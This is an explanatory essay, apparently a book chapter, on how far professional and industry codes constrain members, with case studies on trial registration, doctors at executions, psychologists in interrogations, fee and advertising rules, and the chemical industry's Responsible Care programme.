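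Registering a trial takes a few hours, so C was small under the editors' rule. The loss from failing to register, S, could be the publication of several years' work. Editors could ask every author for a registration number, so p, the chance of being caught, should have been close to one. A single journal that turned away unregistered trials would have lost good papers to its rivals, but 12 journals adopted the rule at once and so protected one another, much as Luegenbiehl and Davis say engineers do when they all refuse to cut a safety margin.

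Journals published many unregistered trials anyway. The table classifies 323 randomised trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that high-impact journals published in 2008. A trial's primary outcome is the result its designers chose in advance as the main test of the treatment.

| Registration | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial ended, with a clear primary outcome | 147 | 45.5% |
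| None | 89 | 27.6% |
| After the trial ended | 45 | 13.9% |
| No clear primary outcome | 39 | 12% |
| After the trial ended, with no clear primary outcome | 3 | 0.9% |

Even the 147 trials in the first row met a looser standard than the editors' rule, which called for registration before the first patient enrolled. Some of the shortfall arose because the rule bound only the committee's member journals. Scores of others had adopted it by 2007, but a journal that hadn't could still publish an unregistered trial.

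Registration also did not guarantee that researchers reported the outcomes they had registered. Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) showed some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. In 23 of these it was clear which result the change favoured, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant one. Ewart, Lausen and Millian (2009), in *Undisclosed changes in outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, checked 110 trials from five major journals and found that 31% had changed a primary outcome without saying so, and that 70% had changed a secondary outcome.

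Suppose a company registers a trial of a blood pressure drug with heart attacks as the primary outcome. The drug lowers blood pressure but doesn't prevent heart attacks, and the company submits a paper that presents blood pressure as the main result. An editor who asks only for a registration number will find nothing wrong. To catch the switch, someone has to compare the paper with the register, and the frequency of undisclosed changes suggests that editors and reviewers seldom did. Switching outcomes carried as heavy a sanction as not registering, but the chance of incurring it, p, was much lower.

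Trials that researchers never submit to a journal don't pass through this gate. HealthExec reports that An-Wen Chan and colleagues traced 113 trial protocols approved in 2007 and found that only 61% had been registered within a month of the trial starting. A researcher who already doubts that a trial will be worth publishing has less reason to register it, even though registration matters most for those trials.

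### Doctors at executions

The AMA has told doctors since 1980 to stay out of executions, without taking a position on the death penalty. According to American Medical News (2004), the AMA's policy on lethal injection forbids acts such as choosing injection sites, starting intravenous lines, supervising the drugs and monitoring the prisoner's vital signs. A doctor may certify a death only after someone else has declared it.

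For *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection*, Farber and colleagues (2001) sent 1,000 randomly chosen practising doctors in the United States a questionnaire about ten ways of taking part, eight of which the AMA disallowed. Of those who replied, 41% said they would do at least one of the eight, and 25% would do five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject, so the AMA's policy can't have influenced many of the answers. Doctors who approved of the death penalty or felt a duty to society were more willing to take part.

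Saying yes on a questionnaire doesn't commit a doctor to anything, and doctors responded differently to real requests. In 2006 a federal judge ordered Missouri to have an anaesthesiologist oversee its lethal injections. State officials wrote to nearly 300 of them and found none willing. If anaesthesiologists had been as willing as the doctors in the survey, about 75 would have agreed to do five or more of the forbidden acts. Some probably feared publicity, and the president of their society had urged members that summer to keep away from executions. Persuasion may therefore have worked in the specialty that states most wanted, but the survey and the refusals involved different doctors, so comparing them can't settle the question.

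But a state needs only one willing doctor, and if 1% of doctors were willing, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by approaching 300 at random. A rule that works only if nearly everyone refuses is therefore fragile, as the engineers' rule was in the pressure vessel case.

The obvious gatekeeper is the state medical board, which can take away a doctor's licence. However, the states that wanted doctors at executions also wrote the laws that govern the boards. Black and Sade (2007), in *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, counted 17 states that required a doctor's participation and 18 that permitted it. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, concluded from the statutes that the boards in most of these states had little room to act. North Carolina's board tried to act, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that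 a 1909 law requiring a doctor to certify executions overrode the board's authority (The Intercept, 2017). Georgia's legislature prevented its board from disciplining doctors over executions.

The American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists who have passed its examinations, is a private body, so state licensing laws did not stop it from acting. From 15 February 2010, its own standards included the AMA's rule on executions. Its *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) says that certificates "may be revoked" if the board determines that an anaesthesiologist took part in a lethal injection. This changed the penalty for ignoring the AMA's rule, although the rule's text had hardly changed. According to KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections*, loss of certification would keep an anaesthesiologist out of most hospitals.

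Two ethicists objected that this went too far. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) summarises their argument that private groups such as the AMA may oppose the practice and expel members who engage in it, but a certifying body shouldn't take away their certification. They distinguish penalties doctors can ignore from those that could end a career. They have a point, because few anaesthesiologists can work without the board's certificate, and the board was punishing something that state law allowed. But a profession will struggle to enforce rules its members dislike if it can only impose penalties they can ignore.

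Amnesty International USA welcomed the policy but predicted it would have little effect on executions, because states could stop using anaesthesiologists or change their procedures. States had three ways around the rule, which correspond to the terms of C ≤ N + p × S.

States could pay doctors more to take part in executions. Prison Legal News reports that Oklahoma raised its payment to execution doctors from $300 to $15,000. If losing certification would cost an anaesthesiologist $2 million over a career, a 2% chance of being found out means an expected loss of $40,000, which is more than the fee.

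States could also reduce a doctor's chance of being found out. If secrecy cuts it to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $2,000 and the fee is attractive again. NPR (2024) quotes the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, as saying that secrecy statutes make it hard even to count the states that use volunteers. A Louisiana bill described by Death Penalty News (2024) would have hidden a participating doctor's identity from everyone, including a medical board, which would have kept the anaesthesiologists' board from revoking the doctor's certificate.

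The third way was to use people who had no hospital work to lose. In 2025 a doctor who had taken part in Tennessee's executions testified in a lawsuit brought by death row prisoners. Death Penalty News (2026) reports that he had not placed a central line, a tube that delivers drugs into a large vein, since he stopped working as an emergency doctor in 2013. No hospital had authorised him to practise on its premises. Exclusion from hospitals is no threat to a doctor who doesn't work in one, and the anaesthesiologists' board has no authority over emergency doctors. His name had become public only because the prison warden said it during an execution.

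Some states also changed the method. Many had used three drugs: an anaesthetic, a paralysing agent and potassium chloride to stop the heart. If the anaesthetic failed, the prisoner could suffocate or suffer severe pain while unable to move, which made an expert in anaesthesia especially useful. Zivot (2015) cites research on states' move to one or two drugs. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Methods Of Execution*, Arizona's May 2025 protocol allows a one-drug injection. Alabama went further in 2024 and killed a prisoner with nitrogen gas, with two execution workers present. NPR reports that a doctor then declared him dead, which the AMA's rule also forbids. But manufacturers began withholding execution drugs soon after the board's decision, which gave states a separate reason to change methods. The board's rule probably kept some anaesthesiologists away, although the Missouri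 letters suggest that most would have refused without it. It did much less to keep medicine out of executions, and the prisoner may now depend on a less skilled doctor.

### Psychologists and interrogation

Psychologists also need a state licence to practise independently, and many states' licensing rules use the American Psychological Association's ethics code. That code therefore had a gatekeeper, but the association's handling of military interrogation shows how a profession can write a rule that leaves the gatekeeper nothing to enforce.

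After the attacks of September 2001, the US government authorised harsh interrogation of prisoners held abroad, including sleep deprivation, stress positions and, at the CIA, waterboarding. Psychologists were valuable to the programme. Justice Department lawyers advised that an interrogator who consulted experts could use the consultation to show that he had not intended to cause severe mental pain. The presence of health professionals also helped the lawyers argue that the methods were safe and legal.

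The association's 2002 revision of its code allowed a psychologist whose ethical duty conflicted with the law or an order to follow the law or order if the conflict could not be resolved. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi officials who pleaded that they had obeyed orders. According to an independent review the association later commissioned, the important wording predated the attacks, so nobody had written it for the interrogators. But when the government authorised abuse, the code still let psychologists comply, and the association did not close this gap until 2010.

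In June 2005 a task force appointed by the association's president met for three days, concluded that psychologists could ethically take part in national security interrogations, and set out 12 guidelines. The board adopted them in an emergency session less than a week later. The main limit was a ban on involvement in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. By then it was publicly known that the government counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure.

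Ten years later, in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) concluded that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to write guidelines that constrained the department no more than its own rules already did. An earlier draft would have barred psychologists from interrogation techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. According to the report, wording from a Defense Department member of the task force replaced that passage and dropped the ban. Members from outside the department had asked for definitions based on the Geneva Conventions but did not get them.

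Hoffman and colleagues found that the officials mainly wanted to please the department, which employed many psychologists, paid for their research and had trained some of them to prescribe drugs. The department was also deciding whether psychologists or psychiatrists would lead in advising interrogators. The officials wanted good publicity and growth for the profession too. Sceptics in the 1970s and 1980s said something similar about professional codes in general, and here the evidence comes from the officials' own emails. The investigators reviewed over 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. Like the Press Complaints Commission, they couldn't compel anyone to testify, but the association opened its files to them.

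The report's account remains in dispute. Three retired military psychologists named in it sued for defamation, and in May 2026 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the dismissal of their claims and sent the case back for the parties to gather evidence. The defendants asked for a rehearing. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports their request, explains that the ruling rested on a March 2005 guidance document for military psychologists, which a juror might read as contradicting the report. The court did not decide whether the report was true. If the military's own rules were stricter than the report described, the officials who copied them would look better, but guidelines that only matched an employer's existing rules would still have added no constraint.

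PsychiatryOnline's *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* (2006) reports that in June 2006 the Defense Department announced it would seek advice on interrogations from psychologists and not from psychiatrists, whose association had stricter rules. The psychiatrists' code may well have constrained psychiatrists, but the interrogators got the same kind of help from psychologists.

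In 2008, before the report, members of the psychologists' association voted to bar psychologists from such work. Times Higher Education reported doubts that the vote would stop it, and in 2015 Guantánamo still had six psychologists at a time, on rotating tours of duty. Complaints about individuals were no more effective. Hoffman and colleagues found that the association had mishandled those against prominent national security psychologists to protect them from censure.

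The association responded differently to the report. In August 2015 its council voted 156 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The American Psychological Association's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015) gives the wording, under which psychologists "shall not conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" these interrogations. The phrase "be in the presence of" suggests that the drafters did not want to leave interrogators room. The resolution still had gaps. Just Security's *What, exactly, does yesterday's American Psychological Association resolution prohibit?* notes that it exempted domestic police interrogations, which the doctors' and psychiatrists' rules did not, and that psychologists could still advise on general interrogation policy.

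About four months later the general responsible for Guantánamo, John Kelly, ordered psychologists out of most work with detainees. *U.S. curbs psychologists at Guantanamo* (Risen, 2016) reports the military's explanation that the psychologists could lose their licences if they broke the association's new rules. A party constrained by a code rarely says publicly that the code is the reason. The threat to the licences was enough, without a complaint or a hearing.

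The ban came too late to stop the abuses that had prompted it. President Obama had ended the harsh interrogation programmes in 2009, and a Navy spokeswoman told Risen that Guantánamo now held only voluntary interviews that detainees requested, not interrogations. Psychologists stopped observing these interviews and left the unit that provided detainees' mental health care. Psychiatrists, nurses and Navy corpsmen took over the treatment, the reverse of what had happened in 2006. The order shows that the rule could remove psychologists from a workplace, but it is much less certain that it would have done so in 2003, when commanders badly wanted them there.

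After the vote, about 50 angry members of the association's military psychology division met, and the division's president said they might consider breaking away. Unlike newspapers or public relations consultants, however, psychologists can't escape their association's code by resigning if their state uses it for licensing, because the state applies it to members and non-members alike.

The Defense Department evidently understood this. In January 2016 it wrote to ask the association to lift the ban, saying that the ban could make it harder to recruit and keep good psychologists. According to the ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*, the department also asked the association to confirm that its position was "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate". If the ban was only policy, a licensing board would have had much weaker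 grounds for punishing a psychologist who ignored it.

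## Fee and advertising rules: codes that served their members

Doctors who followed the medical rules on gifts, scans and executions gave up income or turned down work. American doctors, lawyers and engineers also wrote rules that kept fees high or kept competitors out. Members followed several of these rules closely, even where nobody had ever punished a breach.

### Doctors and their rivals

In the AMA's first code, of 1847, a doctor who treated patients carelessly faced "no tribunal other than his own conscience". The rules on competition were more specific. Doctors could not advertise, and although they had a duty to treat the poor for free, they could not publicly offer to do so. A wealthy doctor was not to give free advice to affluent patients, because that injured his colleagues. Doctors in each town were to agree on fee rules and treat following them as "a point of honor".

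The code also barred doctors from consulting with anyone whose practice rested on an "exclusive dogma" that rejected medical experience and sciences such as anatomy. This mainly affected homeopaths, who treated patients with very small doses. A doctor who refused to discuss a case with a homeopath could sincerely believe he was protecting the patient, but he was also refusing to help a competitor. Haller's *Homeopathy's 'Crossovers' to Allopathic Medicine* (2021) reports that homeopaths generally earned more than regular doctors.

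The AMA insisted that local societies expel irregular practitioners and enforce the consultation rule. Specialists in New York and other cities, who made money from consultations and referrals, resisted. In the early 1880s New York's state medical society voted to let members consult any legally qualified practitioner. The doctors who lost most by obeying the rule were thus the first to abandon it, as the formula C ≤ N + p × S predicts, although many homeopaths had by then moved closer to mainstream medicine. In 1903 the AMA let homeopaths join if they stopped calling themselves homeopaths.

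Prepaid health plans were a more direct threat to doctors' fees. In the late 1930s, federal employees in Washington ran a non-profit plan, Group Health Association, whose members paid in advance for care from full-time salaried doctors. This broke the AMA's code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Medical Association v. United States* (1943), the AMA and its Washington affiliate expelled or threatened to expel doctors who worked for the plan, kept other doctors from consulting with them, and pressed hospitals to turn away their patients.

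Expulsion from a public relations society does little harm to a consultant, but a surgeon can't operate if no hospital will grant them privileges. The medical societies had enough influence over hospitals to have them shut out surgeons, and the anaesthesiologists' board later relied on hospitals in the same way to enforce its rule on executions.

A jury convicted the two associations in 1941 of conspiring to restrain trade, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The fines were only $2,500 and $1,500, according to Time. The trial judge had told the jurors to acquit if the local society had adopted reasonable rules to maintain medical standards and not to restrain Group Health. Group Health still had about 3,300 members in 1943, so the boycott did not fully succeed.

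### One price for a title examination

In 1971 Lewis Goldfarb and his wife were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. Their lender required a title examination, which checks that the seller owns the property, and only a Virginia lawyer could legally do one. The first lawyer they asked quoted 1% of the property's value, the minimum on the county bar association's fee schedule. The Goldfarbs wrote to 36 others. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) records that 19 replied, none offered to charge less, and several said they knew of no lawyer who would.

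The county association was voluntary and had no formal power to enforce its fee schedule. The state bar, which every practising lawyer had to join, had never taken formal action against anyone for charging too little. But its ethics committee had declared that a lawyer who habitually undercut the local schedule would be presumed guilty of misconduct. The Court found that lawyers complied because they feared discipline, wanted to follow professional norms and could be confident that other lawyers would not underbid them.

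Such a rule needs little discipline to enforce it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lawyer examines five titles a month at $400 each, and each takes $100 worth of her time. She makes $1,500. If she could attract 12 clients by cutting her fee to $250, she would make $1,800, so obeying the schedule costs her $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. If losing her licence would cost her $300,000, an annual risk of 1.2% is enough to deter her. Deterring the consultant offered a 100,000 contract would have taken a 50% risk. And if she expects other lawyers to match her lower fee, which would leave her with five clients and only $750 a month, she will keep to the schedule without any threat.

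The Court did not measure what lawyers would have charged without a schedule, so the schedule may only have recorded a 1% fee that was already customary in Fairfax County. But the county association had published a new schedule after 1969 that generally raised fees, and the lower courts found that nearly all its members charged at least the scheduled amounts for property work. This is stronger evidence of constraint than exists for most codes. The Court held that the schedule was illegal price fixing and that the "learned professions" had no general exemption from antitrust law.

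Fairfax County lawyers' adherence to the fee schedule doesn't prove that bar associations were good at enforcing ethics. Carlin found that few of the New York City lawyers who seriously violated the bar's norms ever faced formal proceedings. Lawyers had a financial interest in their colleagues keeping to the fee schedule, but much less interest in whether a colleague cheated a client.

### The engineers' safety defence

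The National Society of Professional Engineers offered a better justification for its fee rule, a ban on competitive bidding that was in its code from 1964. Clients had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the price. If they couldn't agree on one, the client could try another engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The society said it had never enforced the ban, but the trial court found that the society and its members had policed it by contacting other members and prospective clients.

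The society argued that competition on price would lead to worse and more dangerous buildings. Fees were only about 5% of construction costs, while engineers' decisions determined at least half of those costs. Suppose bidding cuts the fee for a $10 million building from $500,000 to $400,000. If the engineer makes up for the lower fee by doing fewer calculations and specifying more steel than necessary, and this adds 3% to the cost of the building, the client saves $100,000 on the fee but pays $300,000 more for construction. A different shortcut could make the building unsafe.

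The argument is serious, and Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the same way. But the society had allowed bidding on foreign projects until 1968 where local law or practice required it, and from 1972 it allowed price quotations for research and development. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result of the case, also pointed out that the rule went further than its purpose required, because it stopped engineers from quoting prices even when the client had given each of them complete information about the project.

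The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but because every contract restrains somebody, courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints under what is called the rule of reason. The Court held that, under this rule, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good, because Congress has already decided that it is.

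The safety argument therefore hurt the society's case, because the ban could protect quality only by suppressing competition to keep fees up. The Court also feared that an exception for dangerous work would undermine the whole law, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people too. A client could still ignore price, and an individual engineer could refuse to quote one before understanding the job, but engineers could not jointly make that choice for every client. If they thought their profession needed special treatment, they could ask Congress for an exemption, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers had.

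The trial judge had made no finding on whether bidding led to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. So the engineers may have been right about the danger even though they lost. *Is Competitive Price Bidding for Professional Services Ethical?* (1995) reports that the American Society of Civil Engineers was still debating the question 17 years later.

### Advertising and the price of glasses

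Professions similarly defended their advertising bans by arguing that price advertising would push practitioners to cut corners. In December 1975, six months after the *Goldfarb* decision, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, brought a case against the AMA. The association's principles prohibited soliciting patients, and its published interpretations restricted advertising of prices and services. They also limited doctors' contracts with health plans, more than 30 years after the AMA had lost the Group Health case. In 1979 the FTC ordered the AMA to stop.

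The AMA replied that its rules were only advice to local societies. It had taken no formal action over advertising since 1955, when it decided in the doctor's favour. In *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the FTC's order because the AMA had expected local societies to enforce the limits and had advised them how. A dissenting judge thought the objectionable rules had been "hardly enforced at all". A lack of punishment can mean that members ignored a rule or that they all obeyed it. Here the FTC had found many examples of societies applying the rules, so it is unlikely that members ignored them.

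*The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (Benham, 1972) is the best-known evidence on what advertising bans cost the public. Using a 1963 national survey, Benham compared what people paid for glasses in American states that banned all advertising of them with what people paid in states that had no restrictions.

| What people bought | All advertising banned | No restrictions | Difference |
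|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, all states compared | $33.04 | $26.34 | $6.70 |
| Glasses, North Carolina against Texas and Washington, D.C. | $37.48 | $17.98 | $19.50 |
| Glasses and eye examination together, all states compared | $40.96 | $37.10 | $3.86 |

The first row shows glasses costing 25% more under a ban. Adjusting for customers' income, age, sex and family size raised the gap slightly, to $7.48. The second row is probably an overestimate, because North Carolina had other laws that pushed prices up. In a few states that banned only price advertising, glasses cost little more than in states with no restrictions.

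The samples were small, with 50 buyers in the first row's restrictive states and 127 in the others, and all the data came from one year. The survey did not record the quality of the glasses, so people in restrictive states may have bought better ones. Benham tested this by asking 19 shops for the price of identical glasses in 1971. The average was $31.70 in New Mexico, which restricted advertising, and $25.90 in Texas, which didn't. An FTC study in 1980 measured quality directly, including the accuracy of prescriptions and the workmanship. According to the FTC's summary, prices were lower and quality was about the same in cities where some optometrists advertised.

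A before-and-after comparison would be stronger evidence. Kobayashi and Muris report in *I Can See Clearly Now* that prices fell when authorities removed such barriers. Muris formerly chaired the FTC, which had campaigned to remove them, but the finding agrees with Benham's.

Benham's prices reflect state rules rather than voluntary codes. State boards of optometry could seek injunctions or suspend a licence for up to a year. A private association could only expel a member, and many optometrists never joined one, as Haas-Wilson (1986) points out in *The Effect of Commercial Practice Restrictions*. A voluntary ban would probably have raised prices less. But optometrists strongly supported the state rules, as Larson's theory of professions would predict. One in Washington, D.C., which had no restrictions, told Benham that a ban would be the first item on the agenda if optometrists ever got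 control.

A code can therefore constrain its members without benefiting anyone else. A ban on advertising lower prices constrains optometrists, and their customers pay more as a result. A harmful rule can also be easier for a profession to enforce than a useful one, because members who profit from the harmful rule will watch one another without being asked.

### Safety rules and antitrust law

The threat of antitrust action led the AMA to change its code. In 1976 it announced that doctors could publish their fees, and in 1980 it dropped the ban on solicitation. The dissenting judge in the appeals court thought the AMA had begun revising the code in response to the antitrust ruling in *Goldfarb*, before the FTC sued, while the majority stressed that the revisions appeared only after the suit. In 1982 the Supreme Court split 4–4, leaving the FTC's order in place.

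But antitrust law can also threaten rules that protect the public. The "contract between professionals" that Luegenbiehl and Davis describe lets engineers refuse unsafe work in the same way that the fee schedule let lawyers refuse a lower fee. Both are agreements among competitors to restrain themselves, so both may break the law.

If the engineers who design pressure vessels agreed not to sign any design without 40 hours of testing, the rule would probably raise fees and might save lives. The engineers could argue that it improved competition by giving clients who can't judge a design some assurance of quality, but after the 1978 ruling they couldn't argue that the lives saved were worth the loss of competition.

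The courts and the FTC have left professions some room to regulate their members. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court noted that other courts had upheld marketing restraints that protected people from unsafe products without harming competition. It also let the society apply for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun wanted to go further and leave open whether benefits other than competition could justify a professional rule. The FTC's order allowed the AMA to keep policing false or deceptive advertising.

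The U.S. Supreme Court later became more cautious about condemning professional rules. *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999) concerned a code that restricted dentists' advertising of discounts and quality. About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association. The Court held that a "quick look" was not enough to condemn the restrictions, because their effect on competition was not obvious. Wiggin and Dana, a law firm, notes that the justices recognised how hard it is for patients to make informed choices about professional services. Dentists who restrict one another's advertising therefore have a better chance in court than engineers who refuse to quote a price, but they may have to go through a long case to learn whether their rule is legal.

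A state can impose a restriction that would be illegal if competitors agreed on it among themselves. In *Goldfarb* the Virginia bar claimed this protection and lost, because the state had never required the bar to support the fee schedule. In 1977 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to Arizona's limits on lawyers' advertising because the state had imposed them, but it struck them down on free speech grounds. A profession that wants every member to accept an expensive safety rule is legally safest if it persuades the legislature to require the rule. The government assured the engineers that they remained free to lobby for such laws.

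## Chemical and nuclear companies: voluntary codes with and without outside pressure

Industry associations write codes for companies that compete with one another. A chemical company that pays for cleaner equipment can lose sales to a rival that doesn't, and AI developers that promise expensive safety tests have the same problem. Antitrust law also makes it risky for an association to punish companies that don't follow its code. Pitofsky, who chaired the FTC at the time, warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that self-regulation can give companies a chance to damage competitors they fear they can't beat in the market.

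The American chemical and nuclear industries each responded to a disaster by setting up a scheme to regulate themselves. Federal agencies also regulated both industries, but only the nuclear scheme was backed by a regulator that could shut a plant after hearing what the industry's own inspectors found.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

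King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had ten principles and six detailed codes setting out more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by redesigning a production process, or by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress, and no outsider had to check it. A board member called the industry association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one.

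Supporters thought the code could work without expulsions. Chief executives met regularly and could embarrass a colleague whose company was falling behind, and managers could teach one another cheap ways to cut pollution. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that some companies apparently resigned under pressure to improve, but resigning would not necessarily have reduced their pollution.

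### Which companies belonged

A voluntary scheme without sanctions tends to attract the companies that most need the reputation it offers, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose a pollution lawsuit would cost a chemical company 10 million, and membership would reduce that by 2 million by making the company look careful. A clean company with a 1% chance of being sued each year would gain 20,000 a year on average from joining, while a dirty one with a 5% chance would gain 100,000. If dues and paperwork cost 50,000 a year, only the dirty company has a financial reason to join.

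Now suppose the association requires members to run equipment that costs 150,000 a year, which the clean company already has. The dirty company stays out, so outsiders can take membership as a sign that a company is clean. Membership may then be worth 50,000 to the clean company.

King and Lenox looked for this pattern in the emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted anything above the prediction as poor performance. In 1990, companies that performed poorly on this measure were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names.

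King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain from the protection Responsible Care offered. But the association required all existing members to adopt the code, so most of the 1990 members must have joined before there was a code to attract them. King and Lenox also found little difference between existing members and the companies that joined or left later. Their data show that a relatively dirty group adopted the code, but they are weak evidence that its reputation attracted dirty companies.

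### Emissions

The whole industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. But members improved more slowly than non-members, compared with other plants in their line of business. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and other companies was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the code slowed members' improvement, and are more confident that it didn't speed it up. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

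Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They needed something that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey makes it cheaper for Dow to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

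By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that companies don't spread cleaner technology between their plants, for example from Dow's New Jersey plants to its Louisiana ones. If they do, the estimate could be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on their assumptions, but the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that the code didn't reduce emissions, which King and Lenox also reached using a different method.

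One possible reason members polluted more is that companies that sign a code may face less scrutiny from activists and regulators, and so feel freer to postpone expensive work. Economists call this moral hazard. This explanation is plausible, but neither study observed managers making such decisions.

### Accidents

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found 304 between 1988 and 2001. The table uses figures from their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

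| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, observed | 1.12 |
| Members, observed | 1.59 |
| Members, as the model predicts with the code | 1.32 |
| Members, as the model predicts without the code | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. The 69% comes from the last two rows, so it depends on the model's estimate of how dangerous members' plants would have been without the code. For that estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used hazardous air pollutants as a share of each company's toxic emissions. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so companies that emitted a lot of them could meet the code's pollution rules at little extra cost and were more likely to join. Equipment that cleans exhaust gases doesn't stop a tank from exploding, so this share shouldn't affect accidents directly.

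The argument is reasonable, but the model has a surprising implication. Members' plants were more hazardous on average, but without the code they would supposedly have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the code had no significant effect on fatal accidents. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 30% of members' observed rate. This estimate is more plausible, and a reduction of that size would still be valuable.

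Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with emissions to the cost of each goal. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits. It often takes only closer attention from managers, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting emissions usually takes new equipment, and it brought little financial return for the many toxic chemicals that no law restricted. In the formula C ≤ N + p × S, C was small for accidents and large for emissions. Even a code with almost no sanctions can prompt companies to do something that already saves them money.

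The code also seems to have protected the industry's reputation, as intended. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its new institution. Sceptics would say that the code won legitimacy while pollution continued, though outsiders had some reason to trust members more if they really were having fewer accidents.

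### Auditors and expulsion

The association later tightened the code. In 2002 an industry spokesman responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required members to be certified by outside auditors. According to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King and Lenox's research contributed directly to the reform.

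The change made a good test because researchers could compare members with non-members before and after it. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) did this for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

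The auditors' focus may explain this. In the earlier voluntary audits, as Nash describes them, a team checked that a company had a documented plan for events such as a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. A certificate for having the right management system doesn't show whether a plant pollutes more than its neighbours.

The American Chemistry Council still reports its members' results without a comparison group. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities.

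Some trade associations did expel members. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, started its own code in 1991 and soon suspended several companies that missed a self-assessment deadline. It ended three memberships in 1995 and another nine after it began requiring on-site inspections in 1998. Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and argued that a programme needs explicit penalties such as expulsion to avoid adverse selection.

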